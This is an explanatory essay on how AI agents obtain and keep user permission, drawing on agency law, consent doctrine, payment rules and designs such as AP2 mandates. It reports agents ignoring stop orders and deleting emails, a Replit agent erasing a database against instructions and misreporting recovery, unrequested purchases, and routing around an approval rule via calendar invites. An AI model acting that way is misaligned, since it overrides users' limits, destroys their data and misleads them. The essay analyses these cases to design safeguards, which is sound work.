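Even a narrow "allow" rule isn't a request, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between the two. If the Lisbon user has allowed purchases under $50, the agent can buy the insurance without being asked. A "never" rule doesn't have this problem, because the agent should obey it whatever the task is.

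### Learning from earlier answers

If people won't write decisive rules, software could infer them from past decisions. Wu and colleagues built a predictor from the answers of the people who had trained the imaginary assistant in their study. For each request, such as one to share a birth date with a booking tool, a person could choose to always share, share once, refuse once or never share. A language model received some of the person's earlier answers, along with their age, education and attitudes to privacy. It also received suggestions based on people who had answered similarly.

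The predictor was right 85.1% of the time. When it could leave uncertain cases to the user, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it then decided only 25.9% of requests. Of the answers it had to predict, 69% were "always share", so a program that shared everything would have scored 69%. The predictor scored 66.9% when it had none of the person's earlier answers, slightly worse than sharing everything. Answers from one to four earlier tasks raised its score to 77.7%.

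The predictor was always right about hobbies and fitness goals, but right only 59.1% of the time about payment details. In most of its mistakes about payment details, it withheld something the person would have shared, which is inconvenient but fairly safe. But overall, it would have shared about 15% of the data that people had said never to share.

Wu and colleagues also tested the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers, which made up about 45% of people's decisions on average. In the rest, people wanted the assistant to ask again next time. Yan's participants had a similar preference for being asked, and a predictor that answers yes or no for them overrides that preference even when its answer is correct.

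A correct prediction also doesn't show that the person understood what they were allowing. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study shared data 78.2% of the time when they wrongly believed a tool needed it. A predictor trained on those choices learns to repeat the mistake, which raises its accuracy score. People's answers can also vary with the design of the permission system. Yan's participants approved the $12 insurance 35% of the time when they answered every prompt and 61% of the time when an "ask" rule had produced the prompt. The people who saw those prompts may have differed, but if the design caused even part of the gap, what a user would have said depends on the design, and a model has no single answer to predict.

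A simpler approach is to turn one decision into a broader rule. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) compared six permission assistants in three scenarios with simulated users. No assistant did best in all three, but user input could significantly strengthen privacy and security. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, but according to Yan's summary, a rule that suited one case didn't always suit a later one. Yan suggests that after repeated approvals, software should propose a narrow rule, such as always allowing messages to one recipient, and let the user confirm it, which makes the rule the user's choice.

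*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter way to reuse a decision. Its system, ARIEL, checks whether an earlier answer logically implies the same answer now. If someone let a bank have their full Social Security number to open an account, that implies permission to give the same bank part of the number for the same purpose. If no earlier answer implies one for the new request, ARIEL asks the user. On public datasets about smart homes and education, its error in recognizing requests that users would approve was up to 40.6% lower than that of a model that simply read their past decisions.

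ARIEL still relies on a model to rank which data is more sensitive, and an earlier approval may have been careless. But its judgments can be traced to a decision the user made, which is often not true of a statistical prediction. ARIEL only covers data sharing, though similar reasoning could apply to purchases. Permission to spend $35 on an airport ride would cover the same ride at $30, but not $12 of insurance, because that is a different purchase.

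## Does consent given at the start cover what the agent does later?

Suppose the Lisbon user types the request on Monday and the agent books on Thursday. By then, the meeting may have moved to Porto, or the user may have decided to stay home without telling anyone. People have long given advance permission to brokers, employees and surgeons, so law and medical ethics offer much guidance on what happens to that permission when the facts change before anyone acts on it.

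### Authority when the agent acts

In agency law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. US courts often rely on the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law by a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if, "at the time of taking action", they reasonably believe from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants them to act. By this test, a request the user makes on Monday is only evidence of what they want on Thursday, and later events can outweigh it.

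An agent's authority extends to acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's goal. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf. Another example is closer to an online checkout. Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books, so Adam may sign a purchase agreement. But if the seller, Paul's enemy from junior high, adds a clause that sends Paul's old bullying claims to arbitration, Adam has no authority to sign that agreement and Paul isn't bound by it.

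Under these rules, as under constructive consent, the Lisbon agent can accept ordinary cancellation terms but can't buy the $45 insurance. Patel's shopping agent probably also exceeded its authority when its purchase started a subscription.

Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, notes in *Ratification* that it also matters whether the principal knew of similar past acts by the agent and did not object. If the same agent bought insurance for the user's last two trips and the user saw the charges without objecting, buying a third policy is easier to defend.

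Even if the principal does nothing, the agent's authority ends when circumstances should reasonably lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the agent reads on Wednesday that the Lisbon meeting is off, its authority to book probably ends then. The principal can also revoke authority at any time, generally even after promising not to, but the revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it.

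The hotel is separately protected by the doctrine of apparent authority. An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes the agent is authorized and that belief is traceable to the principal's own conduct. Apparent authority can outlast actual authority, so a user who cancels the permission on Wednesday may still owe the hotel for a booking the agent makes on Thursday, if the hotel had no way to know about the cancellation.

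### Judging what software believed

Strictly speaking, these rules don't apply to an AI agent, so courts would have to apply them by analogy. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons in which the agent also agrees to act. Kleinberger's (2011) textbook on agency law calls the term "electronic agent", which appears in one statute, oxymoronic.

A court can easily apply part of the "reasonable belief" test to an AI agent without deciding whether the agent believes anything. It can ask what a sensible human assistant with the same messages and inbox would have thought the user wanted.

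Deciding what an AI agent has notice of is harder. The Restatement judges an agent by the circumstances it has notice of. A human assistant who hears "nothing non-refundable" on Monday has notice of it all week, but an AI agent's software may drop that sentence from the text given to the model. Taken literally, the test would then favor the agent, because a reasonable person who had never heard of the limit might well book the cheaper non-refundable room. It would be fairer to treat the agent as having notice of everything the user told it, even if the software has dropped it. The company that designed the agent's memory would then bear the risk of losing an instruction.

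Agency law also relies on incentives that software lacks. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare implied authority to the familiar AI problem that nobody can list every constraint on a task in advance. In their example, a principal tells an agent to spend up to $100 to have a document delivered by 10 a.m. The agent may reasonably pick a $95 courier over a $75 one that seems less reliable, but an agent who spends $150 without authority has to pay the extra $50. A human agent therefore has money at stake when guessing what the principal wants. Software doesn't, and *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) notes that AI wallets can't bear legal responsibility under existing US law.

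Human agents also owe their principals loyalty. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450 and buys it at the higher price because the agent's maker has a deal with the seller. The purchase is within the limit, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. Under the Restatement, a principal can consent to such a conflict only if the agent discloses the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a specified type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A line about "partners" in an app's sign-up terms would hardly meet these requirements.

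### Approval after the fact

A principal can also approve an unauthorized act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The act then has the same effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority, according to the definition quoted in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*. For the approval to count, the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by someone who knows all the relevant events.

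The approval must also be for the act in question. DeMott describes a Colorado case, *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), in which a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a state bar fund for such victims. The other side's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking this money. The court refused to conclude this without more facts, because nothing the client had signed indicated that accepting the payment would approve the settlement.

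If the Lisbon user notices the $45 policy and later claims on it, they have ratified the purchase. If they never open the confirmation email and don't know about the policy, they haven't ratified it. The difficult case is a user who sees the charge and does nothing. DeMott doesn't count silence alone as consent. But keeping a benefit can support an inference of consent, and so can a history of dealings in which the other side would reasonably take silence as approval.

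Ratification doesn't justify designing an agent to act first, send a summary, and treat the absence of complaints as permission. People sometimes ratify only to avoid a bigger loss, and DeMott explains that legal systems therefore limit how far ratification excuses the agent. A user who keeps a non-refundable room because the money is already gone has accepted the contract with the hotel, but may still have a fair complaint against the agent's maker. A company that counted kept bookings as proof of permission would overstate how often its agent had permission.

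Late approval can be unfair to the hotel too. The user could wait to see whether room prices rise, then approve the booking if they do and reject it if they don't. Meanwhile, the hotel may have turned away other guests.

### Surgery that went further than planned

A patient under anesthetic can't revise their consent, so surgical cases test how far an early permission extends. The Minnesota Supreme Court decided one such case in 1905. A woman had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon examined her left ear, found it in worse condition and operated on that one instead. The operation was skilful, but she sued for battery, and a jury awarded her $14,322.50. The trial judge thought this excessive and ordered a new trial.

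In *Mohr v. Williams*, Brown wrote for the Minnesota Supreme Court that a patient's consent authorizes an operation "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". The opinion allows for emergencies, and for dangerous conditions that a surgeon discovers during the agreed operation. But this patient had agreed to surgery on her right ear, and the surgeon operated on her left after finding disease there in a separate examination. It wasn't clear that the left ear needed immediate treatment. The patient's family doctor was in the room and didn't object, but Brown saw no sign that she had authorized him to approve a change, since she had asked him there to calm her nerves. Similarly, if a second AI model watches an agent and doesn't object, that doesn't count as the user's consent unless the user has authorized the model to approve changes.

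A surgeon removing a woman's appendix found enlarged cysts on her ovaries and punctured them. She sued and lost. Barnhill (1956), in *Kennedy v. Parrott*, held that consent to major internal surgery is general unless there is evidence otherwise, so the surgeon may treat any diseased condition in the area of the original incision if sound professional judgment requires it. This rule applies only when the patient can't consent and nobody with authority to consent for them is immediately available.

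Barnhill reasoned that the strict rule came from a time when patients were awake during surgery and the surgeon could ask them. A patient under anesthesia cannot answer, so a surgeon who had to ask would need to leave her on the table and look for a relative, or close the incision and ask her after she recovered.

The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The Minnesota surgeon moved to a different organ, while the North Carolina surgeon worked within an incision he had already made, where stopping to ask would have been very disruptive. An AI agent can usually ask with little disruption. *Kennedy* would support acting without asking mainly when the user is unreachable and waiting would do real damage. Suppose the airline cancels the return flight while the user is in the air, and the last seat home costs $30 more than the limit. Buying the seat would be defensible, but adding insurance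 at checkout would not, because the agent can ask about that before it pays.

### Agreeing once to research nobody has planned

The gap between permission and act is longest in biobanks, which store blood, tissue or DNA for research. Donors can't agree to specific studies that no one has designed yet. Donors who give broad consent agree once to a wide range of future research. Under dynamic consent, as Kaye and colleagues describe it in *Dynamic consent*, donors use an online interface to agree to new projects or change earlier choices, and their preferences stay linked to their samples and data.

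Critics worry that people will tire of repeated requests. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* warns of this "consent fatigue" and argues that consent loses what makes it valid once it becomes routine, as approving Claude Code's permission prompts seems to have become. It also raises the question of how different a new use must be before researchers should go back to the donor, and who should decide. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* argues for a single broad permission and questions whether dynamic consent can secure the autonomy of study-by-study consent without drawbacks. *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* replies that dynamic consent doesn't force anyone to keep answering, because people can choose how often researchers ask them.

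Few people seem to use the chance to decide again. *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* describes an Australian genetic screening project in which 4,081 people made choices about sharing and could log back in at any time to change them. Only 272 (6.7%) changed anything. They made 1,766 changes, 61% of them within an hour of their first selection and about a quarter after the first month. Just over half the changes were from "Unsure" to "Yes".

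*Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* reports even fewer changes in an Italian health study, where 22 participants revised their choices between 2011 and 2018. Half of the changes came within 18 days, but one came more than five and a half years later.

These numbers can't show whether the other participants were content or had forgotten the option existed. Many Google users had forgotten connecting apps to their accounts, so these participants may have forgotten too. The early changes suggest that people mostly use such a page to finish or correct a recent decision. An agent's maker should make a permission easy to change right after the user gives it, but shouldn't assume that users will keep it up to date for years through a settings page.

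### When a payment goes too far

In the United States, Regulation E governs debit cards and most other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. It limits a customer's loss if a thief uses their card, code or other means of getting into the account, provided the customer reports it in time. But if the customer gave someone that access, the law generally treats that person's transfers as authorized, even if they exceed the customer's instructions, until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. If someone lends a relative a debit card for groceries and the relative also withdraws $300, the bank usually doesn't have to refund the $300.

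It isn't settled how this applies to an AI agent that buys the $45 insurance with the Lisbon user's debit card. If the agent's provider counts as the person who received the card, the user has to pay for the insurance, just as they would for the relative's withdrawal. If the agent counts as the user's tool, as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's Assistant under a different statute, the user made the payment themselves. The user could argue that neither description fits, but a transfer is unauthorized under Regulation E only if it also brings the customer no benefit, and an insurance policy is arguably a benefit.

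So the user would probably lose against the bank on any of these readings. The user could still bring a claim against the agent's provider, because Regulation E only divides losses between banks and their customers, but hardly anyone would sue over $45. The rule also affects how a user revokes permission, because telling the agent to stop buying things doesn't notify the bank. A user who wants protection from further transfers has to tell both.

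In November 2026, banks and lawyers argued about who should pay when an AI agent exceeds a shopper's instructions. They were speaking at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. Credit and debit cards also give shoppers different grounds for a dispute. One panelist, a New York enforcement attorney, thought the AI provider should bear the loss in these cases.

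The hardest purchases to dispute may be those that Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, calls "authorized, delivered, and wrong". Wagman imagines an agent with a $5,000 vacation budget that books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend. The payments were authorized and the airline sold what the agent ordered, so the failure lies in the agent's judgment, and no rule clearly assigns that loss to anyone.

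Wagman wants the industry to decide in advance who bears the loss, for example by asking who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Card networks did something similar when they shifted certain counterfeit-fraud losses to whichever party hadn't adopted chip technology. Under this test, the provider would bear the loss for a booking on the wrong weekend, because the bank sees only a price and a payee, and the user can't inspect how the model interpreted the dates. The user would sometimes bear it instead if they had typed something like "book us a nice trip in spring". Signed payment mandates would at least help prove what the instruction was.

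ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in mid-November 2026, avoids much of the problem for now because the user must approve every purchase. Wagman expects that safeguard to disappear. Users would then approve an instruction instead of each transaction, and a gap between permission and payment would become normal.

### How an early permission goes stale

An agent's permission can become outdated even before any payment, because the plan changes, new facts appear, the instruction drops out of the agent's working context, or the task passes to another agent.

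Agents' plans change constantly because they retry and improvise when a step fails. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop of 30 experts, includes the example of an agent that gives a user's address to a restaurant while trying to reserve a table. The reservation fails and the agent moves on to another restaurant, but the first one still has the address. The user wanted one reservation, but each failed attempt can disclose their data to another business.

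New facts can undermine a permission even if the plan stays the same. The Lisbon agent might follow the approved plan and book a trip to a meeting that is no longer happening. Under agency law, a human agent's authority would end once they should have realized the meeting was off. An AI agent will notice only if something makes it check, and if it has already searched the inbox for the meeting's address, it may have no reason to look again.

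An agent can also lose the instruction itself. The safety researcher whose agent ignored "confirm before acting" was Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an agent she ran on her own computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent started deleting in bulk. Screenshots described by Willison (2026) show Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, telling it "Do not do that" a minute later, and ordering it to stop twice more by 6:03. The agent carried on until she ran to the computer. It deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

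Yue believes her instruction to wait was lost during compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the agent's software replaces older material with a summary. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that another user suspected instructions telling the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all of those she could find but might have missed some.

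Her explanation is plausible, but compaction could explain only why the agent began deleting, not why it ignored the messages she sent while it was running. Under agency law, "Do not do that" would have ended a human agent's authority as soon as they had notice of it. For software, notice could be defined as the moment a message arrives or the moment the model reads it, and only the first definition protects a user whose agent doesn't pause to read new messages.

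The incident also shows that an agent can lose a user's limit but keep the access it restricted. Yue stated her limit in a conversation, while the credential for her email was stored elsewhere. When the limit apparently disappeared, the agent could still use her email, so it had more freedom than she had ever given it.

Passing a task to another agent creates a further gap between what the user agreed to and what is done. Under the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so, and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's actions. AI agents often create subagents without asking the user. Jenkins and colleagues warn that if the user withdraws consent partway through, another agent may keep acting on it. The Lisbon user could cancel the trip in one chat window while a subagent is still paying for the hotel.

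### Expiry, renewal and revocation

The simplest remedy is to let permissions expire. If a permission ends after a day, or when the booking is confirmed, the agent can't act on it a year later. But a time limit is a crude guide to whether the user still agrees. The meeting may be cancelled an hour after the request, while the user may still want the agent to pay the rent two years later. Short limits also interrupt long jobs and produce more prompts, which people will probably approve without much thought. Ending the permission with the task works better for one-off jobs like the Lisbon trip, though the agent would then need new permission to rebook if the airline changed the flight a week later.

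Asking the user again after a material change deals with the problem more directly. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for liability law, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "send replies autonomously". If the agent invents a defamatory accusation about someone and sends it, the proposal would treat the product as defective unless it had specific warnings or narrower permissions, or had checked with the user again before sending the accusation.

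Somebody still has to define "material". Jenkins and colleagues consider it an open question when an agent should ask again, and suggest asking when it departs from the expected path instead of at every step. Agency law's disclosure rule provides a reasonable starting point, namely facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. Applied to the Lisbon trip, it might give these results:

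| What changes after the request | Should the agent ask again? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The flight and room rise from $810 to $860 | No | The user set the limit at $900 |
| The chosen hotel is full, but a similar one nearby has rooms | Usually not | The request left the choice of hotel open, unless the user had approved a plan naming one |
| Only non-refundable rooms remain | Yes | The user could no longer undo a mistake |
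| The meeting moves to Porto | Yes | The reason for the trip has gone |
| A new booking site wants the user's passport number | Yes | The user's data would go to a company they didn't expect |

The main drawback is that a model would usually have to notice these changes itself, and a model that misses the move to Porto won't ask about it. Asking also takes time, and the last refundable room may be gone before the user answers. A user could reduce the delay by saying in advance what the model should do if they don't answer, such as hold the room without paying for it.

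Neither remedy would have helped Yue, because her instruction was only minutes old and her circumstances hadn't changed. Her agent needed a limit that compaction couldn't erase, such as the fixed checks in ordinary code that Jenkins and colleagues mention. But someone has to turn the instruction into a rule first, and people who write such rules in advance often just choose "ask".

Revocation has to reach every copy of the permission. One way is to make each subagent check a central record before it acts, so that cancelling the original permission cancels everything that depends on it. Another is to send a stop order down the chain of agents, which fails if any agent ignores it, as Yue's did. The central record is safer, but every check takes time, the record reveals who is doing what for the user, and if it goes offline, the designers must choose between halting all the work and letting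 agents continue without checking. Current products fall short of this, given that Claude Cowork's users couldn't fully revoke access to a folder within the app.

Even a perfect stop order can only prevent actions that haven't happened yet. It can stop a subagent from paying for the hotel, but the first restaurant will still have the user's address.

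## Which capabilities should need which gesture?

Expiry dates and stop orders limit a permission the user has already given. A product also has to decide what the user must do to give it. A typed request might be enough for one act, while another needs an approved plan, a button press or a fingerprint.

### Five features of an act

Five features could justify asking for a stronger gesture: whether the user can undo the act, how much they could lose, whether it affects other people, how private the data is, and how far the act departs from what the user requested. The possible acts on the Lisbon trip rank differently on each feature.

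| Act | Can the user undo it? | Possible loss | Effect on others | Private data | Requested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a refundable room | Yes | Little, if cancelled in time | The hotel holds a room | Name and card | Yes |
| Book a non-refundable room | No | Hundreds of dollars | The hotel holds a room | Name and card | Arguably |
| Buy travel insurance | Sometimes | $45 | None | Little | No |
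| Read bank statements | No, once the agent has read them | None directly | Little | A lot | No |
| Tell the colleague the arrival time | No | None | The colleague gets a message | Travel plans | No |

The room needs the strongest gesture if actions are ranked by cost, but the weakest if they are ranked by distance from the request, because the user asked for it. The note to the colleague costs nothing, but nobody can unsend it.

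UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on building agents, ranks acts by consequence and reversibility. Reading is automatic, and so are edits to a local copy. Changes that colleagues can see and reverse require a notice. Sending email or publishing grades requires a person to approve the exact action, and deleting data requires two people or an emergency procedure. This ranking works well for code, where reading a file rarely hurts anyone, but less well for bank statements, because it would let the Lisbon agent read them automatically if its credentials gave it access. Most developers in Salerno and colleagues' survey would never give an agent sensitive data.

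A single scale from weak to strong gestures can't resolve these conflicts, because each feature of an act requires something different of the gesture. The user has to approve the exact act in advance if it is irreversible. A large sum needs a limit enforced by software outside the agent. If the act affects someone else, the user should see who will receive what. Permission to use private data needs a narrow scope. An act the user never requested needs its own gesture, even if it costs only $45.

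The requirement also has to apply to the capability rather than to a specific tool. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a policy requires approval before an agent emails anyone outside the company. The agent instead adds an outsider to a meeting, and the calendar sends the invitation. The Lisbon agent could similarly tell the colleague about the trip by adding them to a calendar event called "Arrive Lisbon 14:20". A rule about sending information to other people would cover both emails and calendar invitations.

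### A click with a time limit

Web pages used to be able to open pop-up windows at any time. Browsers now block pop-ups and some other features unless the user has recently interacted with the page, a condition called user activation. According to MDN's *Transient activation*, a reference page for web developers, pressing a mouse button, tapping the screen or pressing most keys counts as interaction. Moving the mouse or turning its wheel doesn't, because people often do so without meaning to interact with the page.

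*User Activation v2*, a design that is now part of the HTML standard, sorts features by how much they depend on the user's action:

| What the feature needs | Example | How far one click goes |
|---|---|---|
| A recent click, which it uses up | Opening a window | One window |
| A recent click | Going full screen | Any number of times until the click expires |
| Any click since the page loaded | Playing a video automatically | As long as the page stays open |

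In Chrome, a click counts as recent for five seconds, according to *browser basics user gestures* (2020), whose author last checked the figure in June 2025. *The User Activation API*, from the makers of Safari's WebKit browser engine, explains that only some features use up the click because people would otherwise have to keep pressing buttons to finish one task. The time limit also causes trouble, since a click can expire while a page is still downloading a large file the user asked it to share.

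User activation adds little burden because people were going to click anyway. But a click or key press is weak evidence of what they wanted. A malicious page can ask a visitor to hold down the Enter key, then open another site's window in which the same key press confirms a transaction. This weakness is tolerable when the usual harm is an unwanted window, but it could do much more harm in an agent that treated any recent click as permission to spend money.

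### Buttons that grant what they do

A button can be much better evidence if it has only one meaning. In 2012 Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, in *User-Driven Access Control*, proposed "access control gadgets", which are buttons that the operating system supplies and an app places on its own screen. Their camera button works like this:

1. The app chooses where the button goes, but it can't change how the button looks or cover any part of it.
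2. The operating system activates the button only after it has been fully visible in the same place for 200 milliseconds. This stops an app from slipping it under a finger that is about to tap.
3. The system accepts only input from physical devices, so an app can't fake a press.
4. When the user presses the button, the system takes one photo and passes it to the app. The app never controls the camera.

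The person took the photo they wanted without answering a separate question about camera access. Roesner and colleagues argue that such questions seem unnecessary to someone who already intends to grant access, which teaches people to ignore them. The short delay might also have protected the Lisbon user who was scrolling when the insurance dialog appeared under the cursor.

Some tasks need longer access. A navigation app gets the user's location from when they press "start" until they press "stop" or close it. For a monthly text message, the user would set the schedule through a gadget. An app that requests permanent access could require an extra confirmation. Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps and found that 62% of 143 uses of sensitive features needed access only in direct response to something the user did. Only five of the apps needed permanent access to anything.

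The design also matched what people expected. Most of the 186 people surveyed thought an app couldn't use their camera, location or text messages before they pressed the relevant button, and that it shouldn't be able to. They were less concerned about location than about the other two. A malicious app could still trick people, for example by using location buttons as the circles in a game of tic-tac-toe.

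The apps in that study mostly responded to someone who was using them, whereas people use agents so that they don't have to press the buttons. The idea is still useful when an agent hands the last step back to the user. If the agent drafts the note to the colleague and the user presses "Send", the user has seen the text and the recipient and has permitted one message. Pressing "Send" is better evidence of permission than pressing "Allow" on a request to use the email tool, and it takes no more work. This only works if the agent can't press "Send" itself.

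### What a general power leaves out

Someone who signs a power of attorney lets another person manage their affairs, perhaps for years and after the signer has lost the capacity to supervise. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute for US states, the signer can grant authority to do everything they could do themselves, but even this broad grant excludes some acts.

Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024) requires an agent under a power of attorney to have an express grant to make a gift, create or change a trust, change a beneficiary, or delegate the authority to someone else, among other acts. On the uniform Act's optional form, the person signing must initial each of these powers separately.

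The list covers acts that threaten someone's property and their plans for passing it on, regardless of the size of the transaction. An agent with general authority can sell the person's house but can't give away $50, because a sale should bring in money in return. By default, the Act also bars an agent who isn't the person's spouse, ancestor or descendant from using the authority to give themselves an interest in the property.

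An AI agent could have a similar list of acts that an instruction like "handle my trip" never covers. The list should include giving money away, passing authority to another agent, and buying from a seller that pays the agent's maker a commission. Initialing can become as automatic as clicking "Allow", but users would see this list only once, when setting up the agent, and most would probably leave most of it blank.

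### Amount, payee and a physical press

European rules for remote payments tie the gesture to a particular transaction, whereas the EU's order-button rule fixes the words a customer sees. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains this requirement, known as dynamic linking. The payer must see the amount and the payee while authenticating, and changing either one invalidates the resulting code. If the Lisbon user approves $310 for one hotel, the agent can't use that approval to pay $355 or to pay a different hotel.

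But amount and payee don't fully describe a purchase. A non-refundable room on the wrong weekend could have the same price and payee as the room the user wanted, and dynamic linking wouldn't detect the difference.

Apple Pay shows how to ensure that a person made the gesture. On iPhones with Face ID, the user confirms a payment by double-pressing the side button. Apple physically connected this button to a separate security processor so that even software in full control of the phone's main processor can't imitate the press. An agent that can operate everything on the screen still can't complete the payment alone. But the press doesn't show that the user read the amount.

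Kodathala and colleagues combine the two ideas into a test for approvals. An approval protects the user only if someone who has taken over the agent couldn't produce it and it covers exactly the action that runs. Typing "yes" in the agent's chat fails the first condition when the agent, or anyone else who can write there, could do the same. Approving a whole session fails the second condition.

In Kodathala and colleagues' experiments, requiring a fingerprint on a separate phone added no measurable safety when trusted software displayed the confirmation on the computer where the agent runs. The experiments used simulated approvers and language models, so they can't show how people behave, and a phone would matter more if an attacker controlled the whole computer. The result is still a reason not to make people pick up their phones for every purchase.

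### How Google's protocol records a purchase

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies these ideas to shopping agents. Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two signed documents. A Checkout Mandate gives the merchant proof that the agent may buy a particular cart. A Payment Mandate gives the same proof to whoever provides and processes the payment. The user approves both mandates on a "Trusted Surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code, without an AI model.

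The user may see the final cart before paying. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps, which are roughly these:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant returns a signed description of it.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to the Trusted Surface.
3. The Trusted Surface displays them, checks who the user is (with a fingerprint, for example) and signs them with the user's key. Both mandates include a hash of the merchant's description, which is a short code that changes if any detail of the cart changes.
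4. The payment provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the current cart and starts the payment. The payment processor makes its own check, and both return signed receipts.

When the user won't be there to see the cart, they approve limits instead:

1. The agent drafts "open" mandates, which contain conditions that a purchase must meet. The user approves them on the Trusted Surface and leaves.
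2. The open mandates name the agent's own key, so that no other agent can use them. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task.
3. The agent later fills a cart and signs "closed" mandates for it with that key.
4. The payment provider and the merchant receive the open and closed mandates and check in ordinary code that the purchase meets the conditions.
5. If a condition can't be resolved, the merchant or payment provider can return an error that brings the user back to approve the actual cart.

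For the Lisbon trip, the conditions would determine whether the agent could buy insurance. If the user had approved up to $500 for that airline, a $400 flight with $45 of insurance would pass. If the conditions allowed only a flight, the airline should reject a cart that included insurance. The overall $900 limit is harder to apply because the airline and the hotel each check only their own sale. The user would probably have to divide the budget between them.

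AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This is meant to stop the agent from buying twice on one permission. But the rule only works if the shopping agent obeys it, and AP2 elsewhere treats that agent as a potential attacker, so payment providers should track used mandates themselves.

After a purchase, the mandates and receipts can prove what was in the cart, what it cost, which conditions applied and which keys were used to sign. AP2 describes them as evidence of what the user and each company saw. The agent's provider can sign with its own key instead of the user's, but this weakens the evidence because the record then proves only that the provider vouched for the user's approval. Even with the user's key, a signature shows what the user saw only if the screen accurately displayed what was being signed, a limit that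 Kodathala and colleagues point out for such signatures in general.

### A valid signature on an unwanted purchase

Complete records may not show whether the user wanted a purchase. Aashis Luitel's Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which someone tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer has an order from the person's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

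AP2 could prevent this purchase if the retailer required a mandate, since the user never signed one for the shirt. It would offer less protection if the user had signed an open mandate for clothes the day before and it hadn't expired. It would also fail if the agent misread "find" as "buy" and drafted a purchase, and the user then approved it with a fingerprint without reading the screen. The mandate would be valid, and the record wouldn't include the agent's misreading, because AP2 explicitly leaves open how an agent works out what its user wants.

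Luitel proposes that the provider keep the original request and convert it into limits, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchase, that the user approves before the agent starts. Someone settling a dispute could then compare the user's own words with the approved limits. The value of the approval would depend on how well the user had read those limits.

If the airline sold exactly what the user signed for, it has a strong case for keeping the money. But if the agent wrote what the user signed, the agent's provider shouldn't be able to use the signature as a defense.

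Legislation may standardize some of these records. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority. As Fortune notes, the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence that links a user's instruction to its outcome across all the companies involved.

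### Approving one exact action

The same approach works for actions other than payments. In July 2025 a coding agent on the platform Replit erased a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. UT Austin's lecture uses the case to argue that a person should have seen the exact database change before it ran, and describes how software could ensure this:

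1. The agent prepares the action without running it and lists its targets, values, timing and conditions.
2. Software computes a hash of that description.
3. A person approves it. The software stores the approval with the hash, the person's identity, a 15-minute expiry and a number that works only once.
4. Just before the action runs, the software computes the hash again and checks that the conditions still hold. If anything has changed, it stops, and the agent has to prepare a new request.
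5. The software then records what actually happened and checks it against the outside world. The Replit agent had wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data.

For a hotel booking, the description would include the dates, room, price and cancellation terms. If the room stopped being refundable while the user was deciding, the old approval would no longer be valid, but harmless changes would invalidate it too. A user who has to approve the room again because the price rose by $2 will soon stop reading the requests, so it makes sense to bind the approval to a maximum price and keep the dates and cancellation terms exact.

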